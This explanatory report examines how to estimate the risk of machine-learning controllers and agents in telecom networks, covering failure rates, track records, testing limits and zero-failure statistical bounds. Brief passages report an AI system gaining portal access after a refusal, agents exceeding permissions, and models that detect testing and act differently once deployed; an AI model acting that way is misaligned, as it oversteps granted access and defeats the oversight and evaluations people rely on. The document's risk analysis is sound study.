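# Estimating the risk of newly deployed machine-learning systems in networks when the track record is short

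## What a risk estimate needs, and where machine learning works in networks

For most of the history of communications networks, engineers set them up by hand or wrote fixed rules for the equipment to follow. In recent years operators, the companies that run networks, have handed part of this work to machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples or from trial and error. Such programs now adjust antennas, detect suspicious traffic and choose routes, and some change a network's settings without an engineer's involvement. When one goes wrong, customers can lose service, including the ability to call an ambulance. Operators, regulators and insurers therefore want to know how likely that is and how bad it would be, often within months of a system's first day in use. However, engineers developed their methods of estimating risk for machines with long service histories.

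In an invented example, a mobile operator has just deployed a machine-learning controller. The controller reads measurements from several thousand cells (the areas each served by one antenna) and makes 10,000 configuration changes a day, each of which gives a network setting a new value. Engineers do not approve the changes individually. A track record is the number of uses or hours observed under real conditions, together with the number of failures among them. After a month, the controller has a track record of about 300,000 changes.

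### Risk and its three inputs

Risk is the probability of a harmful event over a stated period or number of uses, together with the severity of that event. To estimate the controller's risk, an engineer needs a list of the ways it can go wrong, how often each happens, and the harm each causes.

In engineering, a failure mode is a distinct way that a system can go wrong. A list of failure modes has to include more than malfunctions. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, warns against treating a system as safe because it does what its designers intended, since what they intended can itself lead to harm. For example, a controller that turns antennas down at night to save power, as instructed, may leave a hospital car park without coverage.

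The rate usually takes the form of a failure probability per demand: the chance that the system fails on one use. Here one demand is one configuration change. Exposure is the number of demands over which harm can occur, and for the controller it comes to 3.65 million changes a year. With *N* for the yearly exposure, *p* for the failure probability of each mode and *h* for its harm, the average harm per year is

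*N* × (*p*₁*h*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂ + *p*₃*h*₃ + …)

The table shows a worked example of this for three failure modes. All the figures are made up, and the unit of harm is one customer without service for one minute.

| Failure mode | Probability per change | Failures per year | Customer-minutes lost per failure | Average customer-minutes lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cell drops 200 customers for 5 minutes | 1 in 10,000 | 365 | 1,000 | 365,000 |
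| A town of 20,000 customers loses service for 30 minutes | 1 in 1 million | 3.65 | 600,000 | 2.2 million |
| A region of 2 million customers loses service for 3 hours | 1 in 100 million | 0.0365 (one in 27 years) | 360 million | 13.1 million |

More than four-fifths of the average harm comes from the failure in the bottom row, which the operator will probably not experience in its first decade with the controller. The yearly average is nearly 16 million customer-minutes, but most years would bring about 2.5 million, and a rare one more than 360 million. For that reason, engineers consider probability and severity separately as well as their product.

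### The conditions behind a rate

A failure probability holds only for a given operational profile, which is the mix of inputs and situations that a system meets in real use and how often each occurs. Suppose that 99% of the controller's changes are made in ordinary weather, where one in 2 million blacks out a town, and 1% are made in storms, where one in 20,000 does. Together these give the table's one in a million. If storms accounted for 10% of changes, the same software would black out a town about twenty times a year, up from fewer than four. Such a swing is realistic, since T-Mobile's autonomous network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments during a single winter storm in January 2026, according to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*.

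Operating limits are the conditions that a safety claim covers. A claim about the controller might cover two makes of radio equipment on one software version and exclude hurricanes. The limits are separate from the profile, which describes how often each situation arises. Khlaaf borrows the idea of limits from automated driving and argues that nobody can assess a general-purpose model without them, because it has too many possible applications, each with its own risks. Limits also have to be enforced, and the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that a detector that checks whether a system is still within its limits will make errors of its own if it too relies on machine learning.

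Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system met in training or testing and those it meets in use. The National Academies trace it to three causes, and their examples from vehicles, robots and hospitals carry over fairly easily to networks. The training data may have gaps, as when a controller trained on city cells is deployed in a mountain valley. The data may come from a simulator in which radio waves behave more regularly than real ones. Or cases that were rare in training may become common, as with the storms above. The last cause is especially harmful because learning methods tend to reduce errors on common cases by allowing more on rare ones.

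### Chance and ignorance

Even if the operator knew that the probability of a town-wide blackout was exactly one in a million per change, it would not know how many blackouts would occur next year. If changes fail independently, about one year in forty would have no blackouts, and about one in thirteen would have seven or more. Statisticians call this uncertainty from chance aleatoric, and watching the controller for longer does not reduce it.

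In practice the operator does not know the probability. It might be one in a million or one in 100,000, and the operator may still be unable to tell which after a month of use. This is uncertainty from ignorance (epistemic uncertainty), and more data reduce it. Some uncertainty that looks like chance also comes from things nobody measured, so the National Academies advise engineers to track down its sources. For example, if town-wide blackouts happen only where the radios run an outdated software version, engineers can predict these seemingly random failures by checking the version number.

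Khlaaf points out that software fails systematically, from design flaws that remain until someone changes the design, whereas worn parts fail at random. She concludes that measuring software safety through random failures is infeasible and distracts engineers from the flaws themselves. The warning about distraction is fair, but a probability of failure per demand can still have a clear meaning for software with fixed flaws, because the situations it encounters vary randomly. The probability measures how often a situation that triggers a flaw occurs under the operational profile.

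Engineers express their uncertainty about such a probability in two main ways. The first is a confidence bound, an upper limit on the failure probability that the data support at a stated level of confidence. A 95% bound of one in 10,000 comes from a method that would set the limit too low in at most 5% of repetitions of the same observation. The second is Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief and starts from a prior, the belief about the failure probability held before the data are seen. An engineer who ran the same vendor's previous controller for years without trouble will start with a different prior from a colleague who remembers a bad one, and the same short track record may leave them with different estimates.

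### How aviation and nuclear power obtained the inputs

Aviation's list of failure modes came from accident investigations and from systematic analysis of what happens when each part fails. Khlaaf notes that, for hardware, engineers know what every part should do and have measured its average time between failures and average repair time. Accident history also set the target failure rate. According to European certification guidance for large aircraft, past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which meant at most one serious accident from system failures per ten million hours. They then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft has about a hundred failure conditions that could destroy it, which gave a limit of one in a billion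 flight hours for each. No manufacturer can test a system for a billion hours, so engineers calculate its failure rate from the measured rates of its parts.

Reactor meltdowns were too rare for nuclear engineers to estimate their frequency by counting them. The *Reactor Safety Study*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, broke a meltdown into steps, such as a pipe breaking, a pump not starting and a backup generator failing. Its team took failure rates for pumps, valves and generators from the records of power stations and other industries, combined them, and estimated about one meltdown in 20,000 years of operating a reactor. To estimate the harm, the team modelled how radioactive material would spread over the surrounding population. Three years later a review panel concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The study had drawn on decades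 of records on the parts, and a newly trained controller has no comparable records.

### Four uses, from narrow to broad

**Radio tuning.** The system takes measurements such as signal strength, the load on each cell and which sites have lost power, and outputs new values for a few settings: an antenna's tilt, its power and the point at which a phone passes to the next cell. T-Mobile's *Every Second Counts* (2026) describes a "self-organizing network" that reroutes traffic, adjusts signals and gives priority to critical connections when equipment is damaged. Fierce Network's *T-Mobile CTO* reports that a companion program uses a calendar of more than 40,000 local events, from school football games to neighbourhood gatherings, to prepare for crowds. A bad setting can cause a gap in coverage, a burst of dropped calls or interference in a neighbouring cell. The damage usually stays local, and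 an engineer can restore the old value.

**Traffic-anomaly detection.** The inputs are traffic records, which show how many packets of data pass, between which addresses, and when. The output is an alarm or, in some systems, an automatic block. SNS JU's *The AI/ML landscape for smart networks and services* (2025), a white paper from the European Union's research partnership on future networks, lists floods of junk traffic, forged identities, data theft and previously unknown attacks among the targets. The detector can miss an attack or raise a false alarm. If the system blocks traffic automatically, a false alarm can shut out legitimate users, such as people rushing to buy concert tickets, whose traffic can look much like an attack. The white paper credits these models with high detection accuracy, but accuracy alone is a poor measure of risk. On a network with 10 million harmless connections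 a day, a detector that wrongly flags one in 1,000 of them will raise 10,000 false alarms daily.

**Path computation.** A central program uses a map of the network, the load and delay on each link, and a forecast of demand to compute the routes that traffic should follow. In the systems SNS JU describes, learned models within this program help it predict congestion and route around it. A failure may overload a link hundreds of kilometres from its cause. Routes can also switch back and forth, as each correction overloads a link that was lightly used a moment before. Engineers saw this switching in the 1980s on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, whose routing software used no machine learning.

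**Agents that change configurations.** An agent is a program, now often built on a large language model, that pursues a goal through a series of steps. It takes in alarms, logs, trouble reports and plain-language instructions, and can issue almost any command that a human engineer could type. Deutsche Telekom and Google, for example, developed an agent called RAN Guardian for radio network operations, according to TelecomLead's *GSMA Intelligence*. Because agents can issue so many kinds of command, they can fail in many ways. An agent may misread an instruction and do the wrong thing, or apply a sensible repair to a thousand wrong machines. It may also overstep its permissions. Pearce (2026), in *Autonomous networks are one thing*, recalls an AI system that gained access to an Australian government portal after a first request was refused.

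### How far deployment has gone

BEREC (2022), the body of European telecoms regulators, judged that most AI systems in the sector were still in development. Some large operators have since put AI radio tuning into everyday use. Tomás (2026) reports in *T-Mobile uses AI to reshape network investment and resilience* that T-Mobile's software made more than 11,000 capacity adjustments across 12 cities during the 2026 World Cup. IEEE ComSoc's *Verizon and Ericsson Advance AI-Native RAN Operations with Nationwide EIC Rollout* reports that Verizon is installing an Ericsson controller nationwide for the same kind of work. There is less evidence for attack detection and path computation. SNS JU cites close to two hundred machine-learning mechanisms across its projects, but that count measures research activity.

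Agents lag behind, and *Agentic AI in telecoms* (Okeleke, 2026) found in August that most operators were still piloting them. Pearce describes agents that analyse data, find faults and recommend actions, with acting without human intervention as a longer-term ambition. AT&T's chief technology officer, Jeremy Legg, says full autonomy is years away, according to EconoTimes' *AT&T, T-Mobile Expand AI Network Tasks* (2026).

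Industry-wide surveys disagree about how autonomous networks are. TM Forum, a telecoms trade association, grades networks from Level 0 (manual) to Level 5 (fully autonomous). According to Fierce Network, TM Forum's March 2026 report found that 21% of respondents placed their companies at Level 3 or above and that most operators were between Levels 2 and 3. Accenture, a consultancy, put 79% of operators at Level 0 or 1. These results cannot both be true of the same companies, since the two percentages together leave none at Level 2. TM Forum itself has found its grading tool too subjective. IBM Institute for Business Value's *Navigating autonomous networks* reports an average level of 1.9, which falls between the two results.

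The operators' own numbers are better evidence of exposure than of safety. T-Mobile's press release gives how many automatic adjustments were made and how quickly customers regained service after the January storm, but not how many adjustments made matters worse. EconoTimes reports that Reuters had different recovery figures from the company's technology chief. It is also not always clear how much of what a company calls AI is machine learning and how much is fixed rules.

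The invented operator's 10,000 changes a day is a modest figure. IEEE ComSoc's *Network X Americas* reports that in May 2026 AT&T's network technology chief, Yigal Elbaz, spoke of about 700,000 AI-made changes a day. Many of those may be far smaller than the changes in the invented case. But at that volume, a failure with a probability of one in 100 million per change would happen two or three times a year, compared with once in 27 years for the invented operator.

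## The argument that machine learning is too young for accurate risk estimates

The failure probabilities in the worked example are made up, and many engineers doubt that anyone could yet supply accurate ones. One sceptic, a former risk assessor at the oil company ExxonMobil, wrote the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* in December 2025. The institute (MIRI) opposes building superhuman AI. "Machine learning is not a mature industry," the engineer writes. Refineries have years or decades of records and detailed causal models, while AI developers have benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.

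Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can list in advance the ways in which a learned system will fail.
2. No accepted theory leads from a model's design or training to its failure rate.
3. Developers replace systems faster than track records accumulate.
4. Performance in tests does not settle performance in use.
5. Therefore a precise risk estimate claims more than anyone knows.

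Most of the other evidence comes from the National Academies report and two papers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop of 22 experts. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews the literature on "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. None of the three focuses on communications networks. The National Academies report covers machines that act on the physical world, such as cars and power grids, and includes nothing after the end of 2024. The workshop concentrated on AI-assisted cyberattacks and weapons, and on AI that escapes human control. How much of this evidence applies to a program that tilts antennas varies by premise.

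### Failure modes that nobody has listed

Probabilistic risk assessment, the step-by-step method of the 1975 reactor study, starts from a list of the events that could make up an accident. Jackson and colleagues point out that nuclear and aerospace engineers can list these events, but general-purpose AI can fail in new ways that are hard to enumerate. Analysts then have to pick a few scenarios out of a vast number, and the total leaves out the risk from the rest. Workshop participants concluded that many current estimates are lower bounds, which don't show how bad things could get, though that is usually what an operator wants to know. *Dark Speculation* (2025) goes further and argues that probabilities lose much of their meaning when nobody can say what the possible outcomes are.

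ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, reaches a similar view by considering how these systems are tested. According to its *Test Methodology and Test Specification for ML-based Systems* (2025), engineers usually use machine learning for problems too large or complex to specify completely. Without a complete specification, testers have no objective standard of correct behaviour and no systematic way to look for unusual cases.

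The system may not detect that a situation is new. Many learned systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. The National Academies explain that a neural network learns to represent only what its training task requires. If every cell in the controller's training data ran on mains power, the controller may not distinguish a cell running on its backup battery from any other. It may then raise the cell's transmission power and drain the battery during a blackout.

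This problem is more serious for systems that can do more. The radio controller in the invented case can change only three settings in each cell. Chemical engineers use hazard and operability studies for such cases. A team applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each quantity in a plant and asks what would follow. For one cell, the study would produce a short list of deviations, including too much tilt and too little power. The settings of a single cell are bounded, whereas Ziosi and colleagues warn that frontier AI strains methods designed for bounded systems. If each of the three settings has 20 possible values, a cell has 8,000 combinations, and a team could examine them all.

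Some failures, such as interference, arise only between cells. Two neighbouring cells have 64 million combinations, and nobody could go through all the combinations for several thousand cells. An agent that can issue almost any command has no short list of possible actions, even on a single machine. The premise is therefore true of agents and network-wide effects, but largely false of a single cell.

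Some estimates do not require a list of possible causes of failure. An operator can calculate a failure rate by counting outages per 100,000 changes, whatever caused them. However, counting works only for failures common enough to have already happened, and the regional failure that dominates the worked example is too rare for that.

### No theory from design to failure rate

If each of two independent pumps fails to start once in 1,000 attempts, an engineer can calculate that both will fail together once in a million attempts. Engineers have no comparable way to use a neural network's size and the amount of its training data to calculate how many towns it will black out.

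Learning theory provides guarantees that limit a model's error on new inputs, but the National Academies note that these rest on assumptions that don't hold in practice, chiefly that inputs keep coming from one unchanging distribution. Formal verification, which mathematically proves that a network's output stays within limits for every input in some range, works on small networks. The National Academies note that these are orders of magnitude smaller than the image-recognition models in use, and judged that the method could not give meaningful guarantees for large language models. Researchers who met at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025 set out an agenda for developing the missing theory, methods and tools in *Science of Safe AI* (2025).

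The National Academies compare the best image classifier they cite, which labels 97.0% of pictures correctly in a standard test, with safety-critical systems, which commonly have to keep their error rate to one in a billion. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because a mislabelled picture is not itself an accident and aviation's limit of one in a billion applies per flight hour rather than per decision.

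The committee's answer is to build a dependable system around an undependable part. For example, a fixed rule could reject any change proposed by the controller that would leave an area without coverage. If one in 1,000 of the controller's proposals were harmful in this way, and the rule missed one in 1,000 of those, one proposal in a million would be harmful and get through. This is the same calculation as for the pumps, and it also fails if both parts miss the same cases for the same reason. Engineers would also have to measure the controller's error rate, since they cannot derive it.

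The learning curve, which plots accuracy against the amount of training data, is a partial substitute for theory. The National Academies say that such curves often follow regular laws, so designers can estimate how much data they need to reach a given accuracy. But if errors fall tenfold with every hundredfold increase in data, a controller that errs once in 100 decisions after 100,000 examples would need 100 billion examples to err once in 100,000. The curve also describes average error, and the rare failures that matter most barely affect that average.

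Older automation does not have such a theory either. Aviation's software standard requires more rigorous development when a failure would be more severe, but it does not require developers to calculate a failure probability. Khlaaf's objection to measuring software safety through random failures also applies to conventional code as much as to learned models. Conventional code does have a written specification and instructions that an engineer can read. Some learned models can be read too. ETSI describes linear models, which compute a weighted sum, and decision trees, which follow a series of yes-or-no questions, as relatively comprehensible, unlike neural networks. An operator that chooses a decision tree may give up some performance, but its engineers can check the rules one by one.

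### Track records that expire

A track record applies to the version that produced it. If the vendor retrains the controller every month, the 300,000 changes that the operator has observed were made by a program it no longer runs. The new version may differ only slightly, but nobody can assume so, because small changes to training data, configuration or surroundings can have very large effects, as the National Academies point out. Engineers also cannot simply patch the faulty part of a learned model. According to ETSI, they may have to rebuild it completely, and improving it in one respect can make it worse in another.

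Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe generally wanted analysts to revise a risk estimate when the evidence changes substantially, for example when a much more capable model appears. They also worried that the field has too few resources to keep up. Ziosi and colleagues observe that some of the controls meant to contain frontier AI have no sustained record in real conditions, so a company cannot state their reliability as confidently as is usual in older industries.

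Networks can build a track record faster than nuclear reactors because they make so many changes. The world's 400 or so power reactors add about 400 reactor-years of experience each year. AT&T's technology chief described 700,000 AI-made changes a day on its network, or 21 million a month. If one version of one program made all of them, and they were all of the same kind, a failure with a probability of one in a million would occur about 21 times in a month, often enough to measure before the next version arrived, while one with a probability of one in 100 million would have about a one in five chance of occurring at all. A large operator that replaces its program every month therefore has a usable record of common failures and almost none of rare ones, unless it can show that the record of earlier versions still counts.

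Defenders of machine learning can fairly reply that other fields also took decades to mature. The National Academies note that the Wright brothers accepted far more danger than passengers do now. By 2022, a person who took one flight every day could expect to go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. Even with experience, the older fields' risk estimates were not exact. The reactor study estimated one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years. Since then, at least five power-reactor cores have melted in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, three of them after the same tsunami. According to MIRI's reviewer, NASA's limit for a crewed mission is a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew, but the actual failure rate of crewed launches is closer to 1%.

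These cases show that a risk assessment can be useful without being very accurate, and that a young field can mature. But the invented operator cannot use them to get an estimate this year.

### The step from tests to use

A National Academies committee describes a drone that learned to race by trial and error and beat the Swiss champion by half a second. When the course changed slightly, human champions won easily. Medical models trained on images from one make of scanner lost accuracy on images from another. In its chapter on engineering practice, the same committee mentions a program that told bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background, so it would have passed any test in which the bears stood in snow.

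Risk is also harder to estimate for agents. Ziosi and colleagues report that small changes in the wording of instructions can change test results, and that testers may give a model fewer attempts or weaker tools than it will have in use. Most tests also examine one model alone, whereas an agent in a network will work alongside other programs that change settings. Jackson and colleagues heard concern at the workshop about models that detect when they are being tested, since such models may behave differently once deployed.

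Engineers can try to measure how well a system recognises unfamiliar situations by withholding some situations from its training. However, the result is valid only if the withheld situations resemble the unfamiliar ones the system will meet after deployment, and the National Academies conclude that nobody can check this beforehand.

Some failures go unnoticed while a system is in use. MIRI's reviewer borrows a distinction from reliability engineering between evident and hidden failures. A driver notices a flat tyre at once, but may not discover that the spare is flat until it is needed. The network equivalent of the spare might be the software that restores old settings after a bad change. That software may never have run during a month of 300,000 successful changes, in which case the month's record would not show whether it works.

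The reply is that software can be tested many times quickly, whereas nobody can put a thousand nuclear reactors through meltdowns to see how often the safeguards work. If the controller takes a hundredth of a second per decision, 100 computers can run it through 864 million decisions in a day. A failure with a probability of one in 100 million would appear eight or nine times in that day, compared with once in 27 years on the live network.

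That holds only if the test inputs occur in the same proportions as in real use. ETSI therefore recommends weighting each test case by how likely it is in operation. Suppose that half of 1,000 test cases are storms, and that the controller fails 50 of the storm cases and none of the others. The raw failure rate is 5%. If storms make up 1% of real changes, the weighted rate is 0.1%, and if they make up 10%, it is 1%. But ETSI also notes that nobody knows the true distribution, so testers have to choose their examples by best guess. More computers allow more tests, which reduce the error due to chance but not the error from a wrong guess.

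Testing is therefore most informative for a narrow controller whose inputs the operator has recorded for years, and least informative for an agent that reads free text, because no one has a record of everything people might write to it. In both cases a failed test is better evidence than a passed one, because it proves that the failure can happen.

### Precise estimates and useful ones

Jackson and colleagues report a worry among workshop participants that detailed risk models built on thin data give a "false sense of accuracy". Each added input may also be linked to the others, so five inputs have ten possible links and ten inputs have 45. Most current risk models treat every pair as independent, although a machine-learning system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the next.

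The data are thin. Benchmarks show whether a capability exists, but not how likely anyone is to use it or what would result. Incident records are incomplete and often do not show whether AI contributed. Nobody can check predictions of catastrophe against actual events, the way insurers check flood models against floods, because the catastrophes have not happened. This last problem is much smaller in networks, where outages happen every year and operators can check forecasts against them.

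Touzet, Papadatos, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, defend putting numbers on AI risk now. They argue that a numerical estimate can be broken into parts, compared with incident data and corrected. It can also include a confidence level, which they consider most useful when uncertainty is high. They accept that the estimate is only as valid as its assumptions.

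Murray, Barrett, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, call the field nascent and warn that benchmark scores are not measures of risk. They still believe they can make overall claims "with high confidence" by giving each input a range and carrying the ranges through the calculation. That seems too strong, because ranges on the inputs cannot make up for a failure mode that the analysts left out. Murray and Papadatos also co-wrote the workshop report, so some of the same people made the case for quantification and detailed its weaknesses. Murray and colleagues agree with the sceptics on much of the evidence but disagree with them about whether a rough number is better than none.

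Even when an estimate is rough, an assessor can state how uncertain it is. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an assessor who replaces a 40% chance of inaccurate output with a range of 25% to 50%. It also recommends describing how strong the knowledge behind the range is. Whoever uses the range must then choose which end to act on. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the upper end as the cautious choice and the lower end as a way to avoid unnecessary regulation.

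The same paper points out that a probability depends on how one defines the event. A failure can be very unlikely on any one change and still likely within a year, so an assessor has to state whether the range is for one change or for a year.

Even a very wide range of risk estimates can be enough to make a decision. Suppose the invented operator knows only that the probability of a regional failure lies between one in 10 million and one in a billion per change. The average harm is then between 1.3 million and 131 million customer-minutes a year. The operator considers having an engineer approve every change that affects more than 100 cells, which it expects to prevent nine-tenths of these failures. If customers lose 500,000 minutes of service a year to the delays, approval is worthwhile anywhere in the range. If they lose 5 million, approval is worthwhile in only part of the range, and the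 operator needs better evidence.

The nine-tenths figure is also uncertain. Studies cited by the National Academies found that human monitoring of robots breaks down as tasks become more complex and the robots more numerous. Few operators could say how often their engineers approve or make a bad change. Operators often need to know how the controller compares with those engineers, and it would be unfair to demand a precise failure rate for the controller alone.

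However, a controller with the same failure rate per change as engineers can still carry more risk, because it may make more changes. If engineers made 100 changes a day and the controller makes 10,000, the same failure probability per change produces a hundred times as many failures. An operator that wants to compare the controller with engineers should also do so early, because Jackson and colleagues warn that data on activity without AI will become harder to obtain as AI becomes part of ordinary work. The operator could avoid this problem by leaving some comparable areas under manual control for a time.

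### High risk, unknown risk and undeveloped methods

People who call machine learning immature may mean that its risk is high, that its risk is unknown, or that the methods for estimating its risk are undeveloped. None of these claims implies the others. A new controller with no track record has an unknown risk, which may be lower than that of the engineers it replaced. A traffic filter that blocks one legitimate user in ten has a high risk, which is easy to measure in an afternoon without advanced methods.

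MIRI's reviewer first points to the lack of historical data and the inadequacy of current methods. The reviewer then cites a 2023 survey of AI experts, whose median answer was a 5–10% chance of human extinction, and concludes that a mature industry facing such a risk would halt. The reviewer argues, reasonably, that with extinction at stake this conclusion would hold even if the estimate were off by several orders of magnitude. But the high estimate comes from opinions about superhuman AI. It is not supported by the immaturity of the methods, which is a reason to expect error in either direction.

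The claim that methods are undeveloped has the best support, since the National Academies, the workshop participants and Ziosi and colleagues all reach this conclusion from different starting points. The claim is strongest for general-purpose agents. Ziosi and colleagues note that existing AI risk standards mainly address narrow systems, a category that includes most radio controllers and traffic detectors.

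Whether the risk is unknown depends on the type of failure. Operators can count dropped calls and single-cell outages within weeks, so they can estimate the risk of these even for a new system. The risk is unknown for a failure that might black out a region once in decades, and for most of what an agent with broad permissions might do.

These works do not show that the risk in networks is high. The crashes, misdiagnoses and hypothetical catastrophes they discuss involve other uses of the technology, with different safeguards and consequences. Showing that the risk in networks is high would require evidence from network outages, near misses and failed tests.

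## What a period without failures proves

In its first month the invented operator's controller makes 300,000 configuration changes. Suppose none blacks out a town. This clean record (one without failures) rules out the higher failure probabilities, because a controller that often caused blackouts would probably have caused one by now. No engineer would conclude that the failure probability of such software is zero, although dividing zero failures by 300,000 changes gives that figure. Which probabilities the record rules out depends on the number of changes, what the operator had good reason to believe beforehand, and whether changes fail independently of one another.

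### The zero-failure bound

If every change fails with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that *n* changes all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find a 95% confidence bound, an engineer looks for the value of *p* at which a clean run of this length would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

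*n* ≈ 3/*p*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The table applies the rule to the invented operator and to a network that makes 700,000 changes a day, the volume AT&T's network technology chief reported. The table assumes one version of one program makes all the changes.

| 95% bound per change | Clean changes needed | Time at 10,000 a day | Time at 700,000 a day |
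|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 30 days | 10 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 300 days | 4 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 8 years | 6 weeks |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 82 years | 14 months |

After a month without failures, the operator can claim an upper bound of one failure per 100,000 changes. A controller that failed at that rate would black out a town about 36 times a year, ten times as often as in the worked example. If the vendor retrains the controller every month, no version makes more than 300,000 changes, so the bound for each version stays at one in 100,000 however many months pass without a failure.

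*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the confidence level attached to a bound after a period without failures from the probability that the system meets that bound. Calculating that probability requires a prior.

A controller must also be much safer than the bound to have a good chance of demonstrating it. If its true failure probability is exactly one in a million, it has only a 5% chance of completing 3 million changes without a failure. For a 90% chance, its true failure probability must be about one in 28 million. If one failure occurs, the operator needs about 4.7 million changes in total to support the same bound.

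### The limit on what testing can show

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examined software that had to be far more reliable than anyone could demonstrate. Its examples included the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours and a processor for urban trains that had to fail less than once in a trillion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating the aviation limit requires 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) summarises the 1993 conclusion that demonstrating such reliability from failure-free operation alone would take an infeasible amount of testing.

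Requiring no more than one failure in a billion hours is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini mention that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. The requirement is difficult to verify because there is too little information, and better statistical methods cannot supply more.

Finding and fixing faults does not overcome the shortage either. In a command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the average time between failures was 289 units of running time after 6,380 units of testing, and 1,054 after 74,364 units. Nearly twelve times as much testing had made the program less than four times as reliable. Testing finds the faults that appear often first, leaving the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

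A fix can introduce a new fault, and running the software for a long time afterwards seems to be the only way to gain confidence in the fix. Retraining raises the same problem for the whole program. Reliability-growth models do not help here because they extrapolate the trend from past failures and fixes, and the latest change may have broken that trend.

A Bayesian calculation shows that a period without failures is weak evidence that the next period will also have none. An assessor with no earlier knowledge might start from a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *n* changes without a failure, the probability that the next *m* will also be free of failures is then (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). When *m* equals *n*, this is about one half, so a month without failures gives only about even odds that another month with the same number of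 changes will have none.

Littlewood and Strigini expected that adding other evidence, such as the quality of the design work, would let engineers demonstrate higher reliability, but not high enough for the most critical systems. For a network, the limit depends on volume. Even AT&T's volume would support a bound of one in 100 million only if the program stayed unchanged for 14 months.

### What the assessor believed beforehand

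A uniform prior poorly describes what most operators know. It gives even odds that a controller fails on more than half of its changes, and no operator would deploy a controller they thought was that bad. The most thoroughly studied example of how better prior knowledge affects the result is self-driving cars.

American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. A widely cited study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used classical statistics to calculate that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. The rule of three gives the same figure.

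Zhao and colleagues repeated the calculation with conservative Bayesian inference, which uses only the prior beliefs that an assessor can justify and assumes the worst case consistent with them. Instead of a complete prior, the assessor states an engineering goal, ε, for the failure probability and the confidence, θ, that the developers have already met it. The assessor also gives a lower bound on the failure probability, since a tyre can burst however good the software is, but this bound makes no difference when there have been no failures.

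Many priors fit these beliefs. The theorem identifies the one that leaves the assessor with the least confidence in a required bound *b*, where *b* is higher than ε. For a clean record, this worst-case prior puts probability θ exactly on the goal and the remaining 1 − θ just above the bound. The reasoning is that, among the failure probabilities that meet the goal, the goal itself is the least likely to produce a clean run. Among those that break the bound, the one just above it is the hardest for a clean run to disprove. After *n* clean miles, the assessor's confidence that the failure probability is no higher than *b* is therefore at least

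θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)ⁿ]

If the record contains *k* failures, each term of the form (1 − *x*)ⁿ becomes *x*ᵏ(1 − *x*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, and the two worst-case points may move.

To reach a confidence *c*, such as 0.95, the number of clean miles has to be about

*n* ≈ ln[*c*(1 − θ) / ((1 − *c*)θ)] / (*b* − ε)

Zhao and colleagues set the goal at a hundredth of the human fatality rate. The table shows their results and the same calculation for the controller, which has a goal of one failure in 100 million changes and a required bound of one in a million.

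| Method | Miles without a death, to match human drivers | Clean changes, for a bound of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Classical statistics | 275 million | 3 million (300 days) |
| Conservative Bayesian, 90% prior confidence in the goal | 69 million | 755,000 (76 days) |
| Conservative Bayesian, 10% prior confidence in the goal | 476 million | 5.2 million (519 days) |

With these goals and bounds, the classical and conservative methods require the same mileage when the prior confidence is about 50%. Above that, the conservative method requires less than the classical one. The 206 million miles saved in the middle row come entirely from the 90% prior confidence, so an assessor has to defend that figure as carefully as the mileage.

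Zhao and colleagues suggest in the 2020 paper that such confidence could come from looking at what proportion of similar systems that passed similar checks later proved free of dangerous faults. They are most hopeful about simple safety mechanisms that do not use machine learning, such as one that stops a car, because engineers can verify these by conventional means. The network equivalent would be the fixed rule against gaps in coverage. But in 2019 they said that nobody had yet solved the problem of justifying beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from self-driving cars.

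With the conservative method, no number of failure-free miles can support a bound below the goal, because the stated beliefs allow the true rate to equal the goal. Failures also greatly increase the number of miles needed. After one death, supporting a bound of 4.12 deaths per billion miles takes 1.15 billion miles with a uniform prior and 3.88 billion with the conservative method at 90% confidence.

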